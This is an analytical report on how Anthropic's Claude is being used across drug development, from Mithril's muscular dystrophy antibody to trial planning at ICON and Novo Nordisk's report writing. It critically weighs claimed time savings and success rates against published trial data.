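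Both of Mithril's programmes are for inherited diseases in which muscle cells are poorly attached to the tissue around them. Normally, laminin, a protein in that tissue, binds to dystroglycan, a protein on the surface of the muscle cell. In LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy the laminin is missing or faulty, and in alpha-dystroglycanopathy the dystroglycan can't bind to it properly. Without this connection, contraction damages the muscles. Mithril's treatment is a bispecific antibody, which has two different binding ends. One attaches to the muscle cell and the other to the surrounding tissue, linking the two.

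The idea of a bridge already had good support from studies in mice. In 2001, researchers in Basel engineered mice with a LAMA2-type disease to make a small linking protein, and the mice had healthier muscles and lived longer. In 2020, Gumlaw and colleagues reported that a bispecific antibody reduced muscle damage in mice with a form of alpha-dystroglycanopathy. Mithril therefore didn't have to discover a new target. This makes the 18 months less surprising, and it also makes the treatment more likely to work.

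In the LAMA2 programme, mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice and did about twice as well on some other measures of muscle strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

凤凰网 doesn't give the size of the highest-dose group. If it also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a difference in deaths at least this favourable about 14% of the time, so the survival result is weak evidence. The strength measurements are probably more informative, because they show how strong each mouse was, not just whether it died. But a very weak mouse that doubles its strength may still be far weaker than a healthy one, and the article has no figures for healthy mice.

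### From mice to a first patient

Mithril's leading programme could be ready for a human trial in late 2028 at the earliest, if the candidate continues to do well. That is Anthropic's estimate as 龙 reports it. Several things have to happen first, and some of them can overlap:

1. The team repeats the mouse experiment with more animals, several doses and a comparison group that gets an inactive antibody.
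2. It settles on a final molecule that binds the human proteins well and is unlikely to provoke the immune system.
3. A manufacturer develops cells that produce the antibody and shows that every batch is the same. Bispecific antibodies are harder to make than ordinary ones because the cells can put the wrong parts together.
4. Toxicologists give it to a species in which both ends bind. If one end attaches to dystroglycan, they will have to look closely at the heart and nerves, which have dystroglycan too.
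5. The team agrees its plans with the FDA, assembles the application and gets an ethics committee's approval.

Claude can help with the paperwork for all of these, but cells need time to grow, and monkeys have to receive the antibody for weeks or months. The October update came out about 26 months before the end of 2028, which is probably enough time if everything goes well. A failed batch or an unexpected side effect in monkeys could easily delay the trial by six months or more.

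People also still carry out the experiments. Anthropic is working separately on automating them, and in August it released an early version of a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment. Anthropic and the drug company Genentech used the standard to automate a measurement of protein concentration, according to 凤凰网. Measuring protein concentration is much simpler than running a toxicology study.

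The first trial will also be hard to design because the patients are children. US rules generally allow researchers to expose children to more than a slight risk only if those children might benefit. A first trial usually starts with a dose too low to help anyone, so Mithril might have to begin with adult volunteers or find a starting dose that is both safe and possibly effective.

Finding patients may be harder still. By most estimates, LAMA2-related dystrophy affects fewer than about ten in a million births. Children with the severe form usually never walk unaided, so a walking test would be useless as an endpoint. To recognise an improvement, the team will need to know how strength and breathing normally change in these children. Patient registries, which follow people with a disease over several years, can supply this information. Health Data Management reports that Jennifer Lannon of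 Alira Health, a contract research organisation, described running such registries with patient groups. She spoke at the same conference session where Wee presented Enveda's checker. A registry needs years of follow-up to be useful, so Mithril can't wait until the antibody is ready before starting this work.

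## Claude in running and reporting trials at other companies

The accounts of the October update describe planning trials, but most of the work in clinical development comes after planning. Hospitals have to find patients and record what happens to them, and the drug company has to turn those records into a report. Several companies have announced that they will use Claude for parts of this work, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, has also published figures.

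### From choosing hospitals to the final report

A language model could help at roughly five points:

1. Choosing sites, meaning the hospitals and clinics that will treat the patients. Planners estimate how many suitable patients each site sees and how fast it enrolled in the past. Claude can compare those records with the new trial's entry criteria.
2. Finding patients. Nurses normally read medical records one at a time. Claude can read the doctors' notes, list likely candidates and quote the passage that supports each match.
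3. Handling documents. Every site has its own contract, ethics approval, consent form and training records. Claude can draft some of these and flag a missing signature or an outdated version.
4. Checking data. An ordinary program can catch an impossible blood pressure. Claude can also notice that a doctor's note mentions a hospital stay that nobody recorded as a serious side effect.
5. Writing the clinical study report. Statistical software produces the tables, and Claude drafts the text around them. Medical writers and doctors then correct it and approve it.

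The average Phase 3 trial collected about 4.9 million data points in 2025, up from 1.8 million in 2015, according to Tufts University figures presented by CTTI (2026), an American partnership that works on improving trials. The number of patients per trial rose only from 597 to 737, so the data per patient more than doubled, to about 6,600 points.

Anthropic shows a sample of Claude's safety reporting on the same product page as its Parkinson's protocol. The sample summarises a Phase 1 trial of an invented anti-inflammatory medicine in 48 healthy volunteers. Its percentages are all correct, and it sensibly recommends liver tests in Phase 2 because three volunteers had a liver enzyme at more than three times the normal limit. But checking the numbers would not reveal two omissions. The sample counts two serious side effects without describing either, and a safety doctor would ask about those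 first. It also leaves out the three volunteers' bilirubin, which matters because a rise in both the enzyme and bilirubin is a classic warning of dangerous liver damage.

### The ICON agreement

ICON, a contract research organisation based in Dublin, announced a multi-year collaboration with Anthropic on 28 July 2026. ICON plans to build four things into Orbis, its existing platform for AI agents:

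- better site selection and study planning, by adding Claude to two tools called OneSearch and OnePlan
- early warnings, while a trial is running, that enrolment is falling behind
- help with designing protocols, to reduce amendments and start trials sooner
- a connection that lets drug companies consult ICON's data and expertise from inside Claude.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*, describes the deal as bringing Claude to 40,200 staff, which was ICON's entire workforce at the end of June. ICON promises a "targeted, role-based rollout", in which programmers get Claude Code, office teams get Claude, and scientific and clinical teams get Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers. ICON doesn't say how many people will have access, and many of the 40,200 may not get it.

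The announcement describes only plans. ICON gave no deadline or target for any of the four tools, and neither company disclosed the deal's value.

ICON runs trials for many drug makers, so it has years of records showing how many patients each site enrolled. Anthropic couldn't easily get this data elsewhere, because the public registry lists a trial's sites but not how many patients each one enrolled. Without it, a model choosing sites would have to rely mostly on hospitals' reputations. ICON's incentives are a little mixed on amendments, though, because contract research organisations commonly charge extra when a client changes the protocol.

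### The claim that enrolment delays up to 80% of trials

Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Ireland, the UK and northern Europe, said in ICON's announcement that enrolment "causes delays in up to 80% of trials", but gave no source.

The wording is close to a line in BioPharma Dive's *Solving the Problem of Clinical Research Enrollment* (2022), a guide that promotes the trial-services company WCG. The guide says that up to 80% of trials miss their enrolment "goals or deadlines", and credits WCG's own data and other, unnamed studies. An older CenterWatch article, *Sponsors must conduct rigorous feasibility assessments using real data*, attributes its figure of "nearly 80%" to Cutting Edge Information, a market-research firm. Neither gives the number of trials, the years covered or how late a trial had to be to count.

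The figure has also changed as people repeated it. *Enhancing Patient Centricity and Advancing Innovation in Clinical Research*, a review article, reports that recruitment delays more than 80% of studies and, separately, that 80% of *sites* miss their goals. Getz (2012), in *Enrollment Performance*, describes a similar case with another enrolment statistic. Interviews produced an estimate that 20% of sites never enrol a patient, and it spread through the industry after a small conference in 2000. When researchers at Tufts counted these sites, they found the figure was 11%.

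Getz reports that in a Tufts count of 151 Phase 2 and 3 trials from 2008 to 2010, 47% finished enrolling on time and 53% ran late, with one in six taking more than twice as long as planned. By 2019, 77% were on time or early, according to Tufts CSDD's *Drug Developers Are Making Strides in Streamlining Patient Recruitment and Retention* (2020). *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024) also found that enrolment took less time than expected.

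These samples also have problems. The 2019 figure comes from 87 trials run by four of the largest drug companies and one contract research organisation, according to CenterWatch's *Recruitment Rates Rising, but Retention Rates Fall, According to New Study*. Trials without a big company's money do worse. *Finding trials for participants* cites British research in which fewer than a third of trials met their original recruitment targets, and later studies in which 40 to 50% did. Trials are also delayed for reasons other than recruitment. *Success and failure factors of patient recruitment for industry-sponsored clinical trials* reports on interviews about 34 company-sponsored trials in the Nordic countries. Thirteen of the trials were late, nine of them mainly because of recruitment.

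"Up to 80%" is probably too high for the trials that ICON's large clients run, although the figure is hard to refute because "up to" gives only a maximum.

Any such percentage also depends on the plan. A trial that enrols its patients in 13 months is late if the company allowed 12, even though it is faster than one that counts as on time because it took 17 months of a planned 18. Companies can also revise the plan partway through, which Getz thinks made his own figures too favourable. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* found that average recruitment time in industry's Phase 3 trials rose from 13 months in 2008–2011 to 18 months in 2016–2019. Over roughly the same period, Tufts found many more trials on time. The samples differ, but one likely explanation is that planners became more realistic. To show that Claude speeds up enrolment, ICON should publish how many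 months enrolment took and compare that with similar trials.

### Finding patients and persuading them

According to Dataconomy, Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said in October 2025 that AI can't shorten clinical trials because strict protocols and timelines govern them. That statement and what Anthropic told ICON's clients nine months later can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Software can't shorten a year of treatment that the protocol requires, but the time it takes to find patients is more flexible.

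The best evidence that a language model can help here is a randomised trial that Unlu and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. The researchers, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, needed patients for a heart-failure study. They randomly assigned each of 4,476 potential candidates to have their records screened by staff as usual or with a tool based on GPT-4.

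| | With the tool | Staff alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The tool nearly doubled enrolment. This is much stronger evidence than a testimonial, because the records the tool screened were chosen at random. But the enrolment numbers are small, the researchers built the tool themselves, and the heart-failure study tested remote care management, which patients may find less frightening than a new drug. The tool also used GPT-4 rather than Claude, though there is no obvious reason why Claude would do worse than a much older model.

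The tool found more eligible patients but barely changed the share who enrolled, which was only about 7% in both groups. *Finding trials for participants* lists some of the usual reasons patients don't enroll, including a lack of interest, the burden of taking part, and doctors or relatives who advise against it. A drug company can reduce the burden by asking for fewer tests and visits, but CTTI's figures show the average number of procedures in a Phase 3 protocol rising from 187 to 301 in ten years.

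The number of eligible patients is a harder limit. If a hospital has 40 suitable patients and its staff would normally notice 20, a perfect search can double the number they approach, but a second search of the same records finds nobody new. For a rare disease, the specialists may already know every patient by name, in which case even the first search doesn't help. Trials also compete for patients. If two companies want the same 40 patients and only one uses Claude, its trial may speed up partly by slowing down the other.

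Accuracy is still a problem when a trial has many criteria. In 2024, Jin and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported that their GPT-4 system, TrialGPT, judged individual criteria with 87% accuracy. CTTI gives 35 criteria as the average for a Phase 3 trial. If errors were independent, a system with 87% accuracy would get all 35 right for fewer than one patient in 100. With 99% accuracy, it would get them all right for 70 in 100. These estimates are too pessimistic because real errors cluster in the difficult criteria, and one wrong answer often doesn't change the verdict. Staff can correct a false match when they check it, but they are much less likely to catch a false rejection because they have no reason to open that patient's file.

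Some delays have little to do with finding patients. *Exploring reasons for recruitment failure in clinical trials* identified 29 reasons from interviews in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, including too little money and late ethics approvals. Sites can also take months to open. *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials* followed 13 academic trials and found a median start-up time of 133 days in those that used a simplified process, weekly progress reviews and a person who guided each site through the steps. The median was 191 days in three trials without the guide. The groups weren't randomised, so the guide may not explain the whole difference. Claude could take over some of the guide's role by chasing missing forms and drafting replies, but the hospital's lawyers would still have to sign the contract.

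### Novo Nordisk's ten minutes

Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* reports that the time Novo Nordisk spends producing a clinical study report fell from more than 10 weeks to 10 minutes. These reports can run to 300 pages, and Novo's writers had each been finishing an average of 2.3 a year.

The company built NovoScribe, a system that uses Claude to combine passages that experts have already approved with the details of a particular trial. This suits study reports well because much of their text describes methods and definitions that change little from one trial to the next, and the results come from tables that the statisticians have already made.

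Sources give different figures for how long a report took before NovoScribe. The figure is 12 weeks in MongoDB's *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes* and up to 15 weeks, for a team of 40 to 50 people, according to AWS. (Both companies supply technology for NovoScribe.) The 15-week figure appeared in Wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants* (2025), eight months before Anthropic used the 10-week figure to launch Claude for Life Sciences. Reports differ in length, so each figure could be true of some reports, but none is a measurement based on a stated number of reports.

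Novo also gives a smaller figure, which is probably the better one. Waheed Jowiya, the company's digitalisation strategy director, says Claude cut writing time by 90%, so that people can start reviewing sooner. A 90% cut would reduce ten weeks to one week, while going from ten weeks to ten minutes would be a cut of more than 99.9%. Most likely, the software generates a draft in ten minutes and the writers spend several days on the rest, but Anthropic's account doesn't specify this.

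Human review and approval come after that. Anthropic reports that review cycles have halved but doesn't give their length before or after. It also reports positive feedback from regulators but gives no examples.

The American company Merck has published a more useful measurement, which includes the slow work of human review. With the consultancy McKinsey, it built a separate system for drafting study reports and counted the time until people had fully reviewed the first draft. According to McKinsey, the average fell from 180 hours to 80, a 56% reduction, and the number of errors halved. If a ten-minute draft at Novo needed the same 80 hours of human work, the whole job would take one person two weeks. Merck and McKinsey both have an interest in reporting a good result.

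There is less independent evidence on drafting. A 2025 conference poster, *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*, tested a language model on patient safety narratives, which go into a study report. The model wrote them from 30 published accounts of side effects from semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic. It scored 7, apparently out of 10, for including core facts about the patient, and 6.4 on an item about dates. The researchers concluded that continuous human oversight remains essential. Published accounts are also easier to work from than trial records, because a doctor has already put the events in order.

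Writing the report takes ten weeks, a small part of a trial. If a Phase 3 trial takes 18 months to recruit, the average in the registry data, then a year to treat the last patient and eight weeks to clean and analyse the data, the total with the report is about 148 weeks. Writing takes 7% of that time, so cutting writing time by 90% would save nine weeks, or 6% of the total.

Nine weeks can still be worth a lot of money. Anthropic puts the cost of delay at up to $15 million a day in potential revenue. The $15 million figure corresponds to a medicine with sales of about $5.5 billion a year, and very few medicines sell that well.

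### Novo's September agreement and Evinova

Novo Nordisk, which now calls itself Novo, announced a broader collaboration with Anthropic on 16 September 2026. Jensen (2026) reports in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that the first project will test Claude Science on the research and development tasks where the companies expect the greatest effect. Novo also plans to use Anthropic's models to write software. It disclosed no financial terms.

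The agreement seems to be more about discovering medicines than running trials. pharmaphorum's *Novo taps Anthropic's Claude AI for drug discovery* (2026) reports that the companies will work on problems chosen by Novo's scientists and computational teams. Novo's most concrete clinical goal is to extend NovoScribe from study reports to all the documents a company submits for approval. Novo also works with OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI's work extends from drug discovery to sales. Claude's contribution will therefore be as hard to isolate as it is at Bristol Myers Squibb.

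Evinova, part of the AstraZeneca group, sells software for designing and running trials. Its use of Claude is the least documented of these cases. The main evidence is a statement on Anthropic's product page from Sean Connolly, Evinova's chief product and technology officer. He predicts that AI will design the clinical trial of 2030 and agents will manage it. He calls the relationship with Anthropic a partnership but doesn't describe what Claude does in the software today.

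The software has large customers. In February 2026, Evinova announced that Astellas, AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb had agreed to share operational data with it so that Evinova could offer benchmarks and better recommendations. According to Evinova (2026), the German company Merck KGaA, separate from the American Merck, signed up in July for the full platform, including study design and document writing. Bristol Myers Squibb may therefore end up using Claude on its trials both directly and through Evinova.

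Evinova advertises trials delivered six months sooner and costs cut by 32%, and cites outcomes published in *Nature Medicine*. It credits these results to its "solutions and strategies" in general and doesn't attribute any of the savings to Claude. The shared data could eventually support a better test, in which Evinova would add a Claude feature for some trials before others, in random order, and compare how long each took to enrol.

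## How far this work could shorten the path to patients

Most of the time savings reported for Claude are hours, days or weeks, while a new medicine takes well over a decade to develop. Anthropic hopes to save more time by using Claude in every stage of a drug programme, including human trials.

### How Anthropic's aim grew

The ambition goes back to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten (Fortune, 2026). Achieving this for medicines would require each programme to take less time, because new programmes that still took 15 years would not reach patients within ten, however many ran at once.

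Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 to support the whole process from early discovery to bringing a product to market. In Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025), Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams explained this broad goal by saying that even if AI became incredibly good at designing drugs, another "90 steps" would remain before a drug reached the market.

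By May 2026 Anthropic wanted to make research and development in the life sciences ten times faster, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026). It had just bought Coefficient Bio, partly for that company's experience of running drug programmes. Kauderer-Abrams acknowledged that biology is hard to teach to a model because many questions have no single agreed answer to train on. This problem is probably severe in trial planning, because a trial gives one result after several years and nobody finds out how a different plan would have done.

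In June, Anthropic announced that it would develop medicines itself, starting with preclinical work on neglected diseases. Calcalist's *Anthropic wants to disrupt drug discovery* quotes Kauderer-Abrams as arguing that to build the right tools for the industry, "we have to live alongside it". Udinmwen quotes a similar argument from the October update, that the best way to find bottlenecks is to get "deeply involved in real drug programs". 龙 reports that Anthropic has also invited outside research teams to propose projects and is offering them credits to use Claude.

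Running its own programmes is a sensible way for Anthropic to find out which parts of drug development take the most time, since a company that only sells software mostly hears about the problems its customers think software can fix. But Anthropic can't learn much about running trials from these programmes until Mithril's treatment reaches people, in late 2028 at the earliest. Until then it has to learn about trials from partners such as Bristol Myers Squibb.

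In an August post, Anthropic also acknowledged that better science isn't enough, because there are policy and operational bottlenecks too. The same post set the goal of having Claude run the entire development process for every type of medicine. Claude could plausibly take over much of the operational work, but it can't change the policies. Although it can prepare an application in an afternoon, the regulator will still take months to review it.

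In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Kauderer-Abrams predicts that within a few years, one person or a small group could run ten or twenty drug programmes with the help of AI agents. He also says Claude is starting to make go/no-go recommendations. In January he was more cautious about trials, advising against letting Claude write them and deal with the FDA unsupervised. He recommended using it for first drafts, to save weeks (R&D World). Needing fewer staff would make programmes cheaper, so companies could run more of them, but patients wouldn't respond to treatment any sooner.

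### Conflicting reports of the October 2025 interview

News reports disagree about what Kauderer-Abrams told CNBC when Claude for Life Sciences launched. SiliconANGLE reported that he said AI can't speed up clinical trials. Cone (2025), in *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences for research using AI*, reported that Anthropic had designed the model to cut trials from three years to one month.

Newsio (2025), which seems to have republished CNBC's own story, has a third version. In it, Kauderer-Abrams says that three-year trials are *not* suddenly going to take one month. He very likely meant this, because it explains both of the other versions. Cone has the same two numbers without the "not", and SiliconANGLE turned a denial that trials will become 97% shorter into a denial that they can become shorter at all.

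In Newsio's version, Kauderer-Abrams also said Anthropic was looking at the slow and expensive parts of the process "piece by piece", which is compatible with his January remark about saving weeks.

### The reported savings in a 16-year programme

Comparing the reported savings with the average length of each stage shows how much they matter. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that it took 5.5 years to get from choosing a target to the first human trial. Getting from Phase 1 to approval took another 10.5 years on average, according to BIO's figures for 2011 to 2020.

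| Stage | Average length | Saving reported with Claude | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and preclinical work | 5.5 years | About 2 years | Mithril's schedule, from its start in 2025 to a possible trial in late 2028 |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 9 weeks | Novo Nordisk's 90% cut in the time to write a ten-week study report |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 9 weeks | The same |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 9 weeks | The same |
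| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | None | |
| Total | 16 years | About 2.5 years | |

So about 13.5 of the 16 years remain. Pourdehnad's team at Bristol Myers Squibb saved too few days to affect the total, and most of the paperwork that Enveda sped up would fall within the two years in the first row.

These estimated savings are probably too high. Mithril's two-year saving depends on a trial that hasn't started, and its head start from earlier mouse studies should have made it faster than average anyway. The saving of nine weeks per phase is accurate only if nothing else can happen until the study report is ready, but companies often start planning the next trial as soon as they see the main results.

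The reported savings come to about six months of the 10.5 years spent in clinical development, or 5%. Most of the remaining time is spent enrolling patients, treating them and following them up. Some falls between trials, when the company analyses results, manufactures more of the medicine and meets the regulator.

Faster enrolment could save more. Enrolment nearly doubled in the Boston heart-failure study, and if Claude had a similar effect in every trial, enrolment would take about half as long. Industry Phase 3 trials have recently taken about 18 months to enrol, so this would save about nine months. If Phases 1 and 2 each take a year to enrol, halving those times would save another year, and clinical development would take a little over eight years. Nobody has yet reported a saving like this with Claude.

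Even perfect drug design would leave most of the timeline unchanged. If a company could go from a target to a first human trial overnight, the total would fall from 16 years to 10.5. Cutting the 16 years tenfold would leave 19 months for everything, about as long as an average Phase 3 trial takes to enroll patients.

Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew that development can be shorter for certain rare diseases because regulators weigh the risks and benefits differently. Patients with a fatal disease and no treatment may reasonably accept a medicine with less evidence. However, development is shorter in these cases because regulators accept smaller or shorter trials, and they would do the same for a medicine designed by people.

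### Narasimhan's seven or eight years

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, expects AI to save much more time. At the June launch of Claude Science, he estimated that it could cut the time to approval from about 12 years to seven or eight, according to MedCity News.

Narasimhan divides the delays into three kinds. Information latency is the time scientists spend finding out what they need to know, and he thinks AI can reduce it almost to zero. Operational latency is the time needed to organise experiments and trials, which AI can probably reduce significantly. Biological latency is the time needed to run an experiment in cells, animals or people. He estimates that biological latency makes up about 60% of the total and thinks "we're stuck with" it.

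Sixty per cent of 12 years is 7.2 years, so AI could affect at most the other 4.8. Reaching eight years would mean removing four of those 4.8 years, or 83%. Reaching seven would mean removing five, slightly more than all of them, although 60% is a round number and may be a little high. Either way, Narasimhan's estimate is close to the best result his own figures allow, and companies would have to do nearly all the work in those 4.8 years instantly to achieve it.

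His 12 years are also shorter than the 16 in the table, probably because he starts counting later. The Decoder reports that he was describing the time from a finished drug candidate to approval, which leaves out the years of discovery. Paul and colleagues allowed one year for preclinical testing of a finished candidate. Adding BIO's 10.5 years gives 11.5, which is close to Narasimhan's figure.

Enrolment could count as either operational or biological latency. If Narasimhan included it in the time needed to run an experiment in people, some of his 60% can be shortened after all. If he didn't, 60% seems rather high, because patients in many trials take the medicine for a year or less.

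Christopher Boerner, the chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, told the same event that his company aims to cut development times by 30% with AI and is well on its way to doing better. A 30% cut would shorten 12 years to 8.4. But MedCity News doesn't report which stages the target covers, and Boerner's main example was screening molecules by computer before anyone makes them. The company could be meeting much of its target in the laboratory. Boerner also warned the industry against overpromising, citing talk of "curing cancer in our lifetime" as an example.

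### Doubling the success rate

Narasimhan also thinks AI could double the industry's success rate from 8% to 16%. Companies would then have to start trials of 6.25 candidates on average for each approval, instead of 12.5. A company with ten candidates would have an 83% chance of at least one approval, up from 57%.

The benefit depends on which phase improves. Phase 2 has the most room to improve, so the simplest way to double the overall success rate would be to double the Phase 2 rate, from about 29% to 58%. The table uses BIO's success rates to show how many candidates would then enter each phase for every approved medicine.

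| | Now | With Phase 2 success doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter Phase 1 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Enter Phase 2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Enter Phase 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Companies would run half as many early trials per approval but just as many Phase 3 programmes, which are usually the most expensive.

Narasimhan expects the gains to come from better predictions of safety and from molecules with better properties, according to The Decoder. Better safety predictions alone probably wouldn't be enough. In 2016, Richard Harrison attributed 24% of failures in Phases 2 and 3 to safety and 52% to medicines that didn't work well enough. If software had identified all of those unsafe medicines in advance and companies had never tested them, the overall success rate would have risen from 7.9% to only about 10.6%. Better safety predictions would also prevent some failures in Phase 1, but the rest of the improvement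 would have to come from medicines that work more often.

That is harder, and Narasimhan himself cautioned that AI has not solved the problem of choosing the right target. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, argues that two-thirds of the failures happen because companies can't identify the right patients, even though the target and the drug are good (SynBioBeta). His figure is hard to check because a failed trial seldom reveals whether a few of its patients were good candidates for the drug. If he is even half right, better trial plans could save some medicines that companies now abandon, and Claude's work for Bristol Myers Squibb would matter more than the small time savings suggest.

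A higher success rate doesn't shorten any particular trial. A team that is 90% sure its drug prevents heart attacks still has to enrol enough people and wait for enough heart attacks. The number of people depends on the size of the benefit and how much patients vary, not on the team's confidence.

A change that raises a trial's success rate can also shorten the trial if it increases the average benefit among the patients enrolled. Suppose only one patient in three responds to a drug. The average benefit in a trial that enrols everyone will be a third of that in a trial limited to responders. Because the number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the benefit, the trial that enrols everyone will need nine times as many. The trial limited to responders has to screen three people for each one it enrols, but it still screens only a third as many people as the other trial enrols.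 This requires a test that can identify responders in advance, and for most diseases no such test exists.

Fewer failures would also help patients who are waiting for any effective treatment. If researchers start testing one candidate a year for some disease, an 8% success rate gives an approval every 12.5 years on average. A 16% rate would give one every 6.25 years, even if each medicine took as long to develop as before.

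### Why trials may remain the limit

The best argument against Anthropic's more ambitious goals is that even very good drug candidates can take years to test. Teslo makes this argument in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, in response to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Amodei. Patel had remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei speculated that with better drugs, trials would be much faster and might take one year. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed.

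Teslo uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, as a test case. Its animal model, a rat without ovaries, predicts so well which drugs will work that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet she counts only two candidates in late-stage development, which suggests that good candidates aren't enough to draw companies into the field.

New osteoporosis drugs are slow and expensive to test because the trial endpoint is fracture prevention, and fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk. A Phase 3 trial therefore typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion, most of which would still be needed to test a better molecule.

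Amodei's prediction is partly defensible, because a *much* better drug would need a smaller trial. By a standard formula, a trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures must record about 250 fractures to have 80% power. If the drug prevents 60%, the trial needs only about 37. But regulators also want to know about side effects. For a medicine that people will take for years for a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines recommend treating about 1,500 people before approval, including at least 100 for a year. Even with that many people, there is a 22% chance that a side effect affecting one person in 1,000 won't appear.

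Teslo makes another argument that applies even to early trials. AI models for drug development learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To get much better, the models will need more data from human trials, which take time because researchers have to treat people and wait to see the effects.

A reader of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objected that she was thinking of today's AI rather than the far more capable kind Anthropic is trying to build. Such an AI might find quicker ways to get the data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. Over a long enough period, this is a serious objection. But someone would first have to show that the simulation predicts what happens in people, most naturally by comparing it with trials, and regulators would then have to accept it. Teslo reports that it took 12 years to qualify bone density,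 a far simpler measurement, as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. She attributes this mostly to scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process rather than difficult science.

Teslo and Anthropic agree about more than her title suggests, since Anthropic's August post also emphasised policy and operations. Her remedies include substitute endpoints and the Australian system, in which an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her informally that companies in Australia can start treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Much of the gain would come from changing the rules, with or without AI.

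The argument applies less strongly to blood cancers, Pourdehnad's field. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which about 92% of blood-cancer approvals relied on substitute endpoints, such as whether a patient's cancer responds to treatment. Blood-cancer trials tend to be shorter, and private companies invested 112% more in blood cancers than in solid tumours. If Claude is assessing trials of blood-cancer drugs, waiting for results will be less of a constraint than in osteoporosis or ageing.

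Noam Solomon makes a related criticism in Calcalist, arguing that AI will produce more candidates than companies can afford to test, which will make it harder to decide which ones deserve a trial. He runs Immunai, which sells drug developers analyses of patient data, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. It seems right, though, and a surplus of candidates would make a reliable forecast of success more valuable. A company that can run ten Phase 1 trials a year needs much more help choosing from 100 candidates than from 12.

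Solomon also predicts that drug companies won't work with Anthropic now that it develops medicines, and that Anthropic won't get the patient data it needs. The first prediction already looks doubtful. Novo signed its broader agreement in September, well after Anthropic announced its drug programmes, and Bristol Myers Squibb plans to expand its own work. The prediction about data is stronger. Bristol Myers Squibb lets Claude analyse its private data, but that doesn't mean Anthropic can train future models on it.

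### Trial results of AI-designed medicines

If better molecules were already raising success rates, trials of medicines that AI helped to design should show it. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results from companies that specialise in using AI. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 medicines (88%) succeeded, well above BIO's 52%. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded.

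The Phase 1 result is encouraging, and it fits the idea that AI mainly improves the molecule, because Phase 1 mainly tests safety. Some of the difference may come from how BIO counts successes. The Phase 2 sample is too small to interpret. If AI had made no difference and the true rate were BIO's 29%, four or more successes out of ten would still happen about a third of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 29% would take roughly 140 Phase 2 results.

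If both rates held up and success rates in later phases stayed the same, about 18% of AI-designed medicines entering Phase 1 would reach approval, slightly above Narasimhan's 16%. If only the Phase 1 rate held up, about 13% would, which is below Narasimhan's figure.

Individual medicines have had mixed results:

| Medicine | What the software did | Phase 2 trial | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
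| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Helped choose the target and design the molecule | 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, 12 weeks | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml on the highest daily dose given at once and fell by 20 ml on placebo |
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Helped design the molecule, mostly through physics simulations | 259 patients with psoriasis, 12 weeks | 68% improved by at least three-quarters on 15 mg, against 6% on placebo |
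| REC-994 (Recursion) | Picked out an existing compound by analysing images of cells | 62 patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain | Acceptable safety, but early signs of benefit did not last and Recursion stopped development in 2025 |
| Intismeran (Moderna and Merck) | Chooses the contents of a cancer vaccine for each patient | 157 patients with melanoma | Cancer returned or the patient died in 22% of those on the vaccine and a standard drug, against 40% on the standard drug alone |

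Rentosertib comes closest to being a medicine that AI produced from start to finish, but the table compares only 18 patients on the drug with 17 on placebo, so a larger trial will probably find a smaller benefit. Zasocitinib is further along in development, and Takeda announced in December 2025 that two Phase 3 trials had succeeded. But its target was already proven, because Bristol Myers Squibb sells a psoriasis drug that acts on the same protein. Zasocitinib's success is therefore good evidence that software can help design a molecule, but very little evidence that software can choose a target.

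Kauderer-Abrams said in November 2025 that it was too early to judge AI-designed drugs. Garry Pairaudeau, who worked at the AI drug company Exscientia and now runs another, says in pharmaphorum that no AI-designed drug is on the market. But in the same article, Oliver Vince, co-founder of Basecamp Research, says he regards the FDA's recent approval of Moderna and Merck's vaccine as the approval of an algorithm that designs a medicine for each patient.

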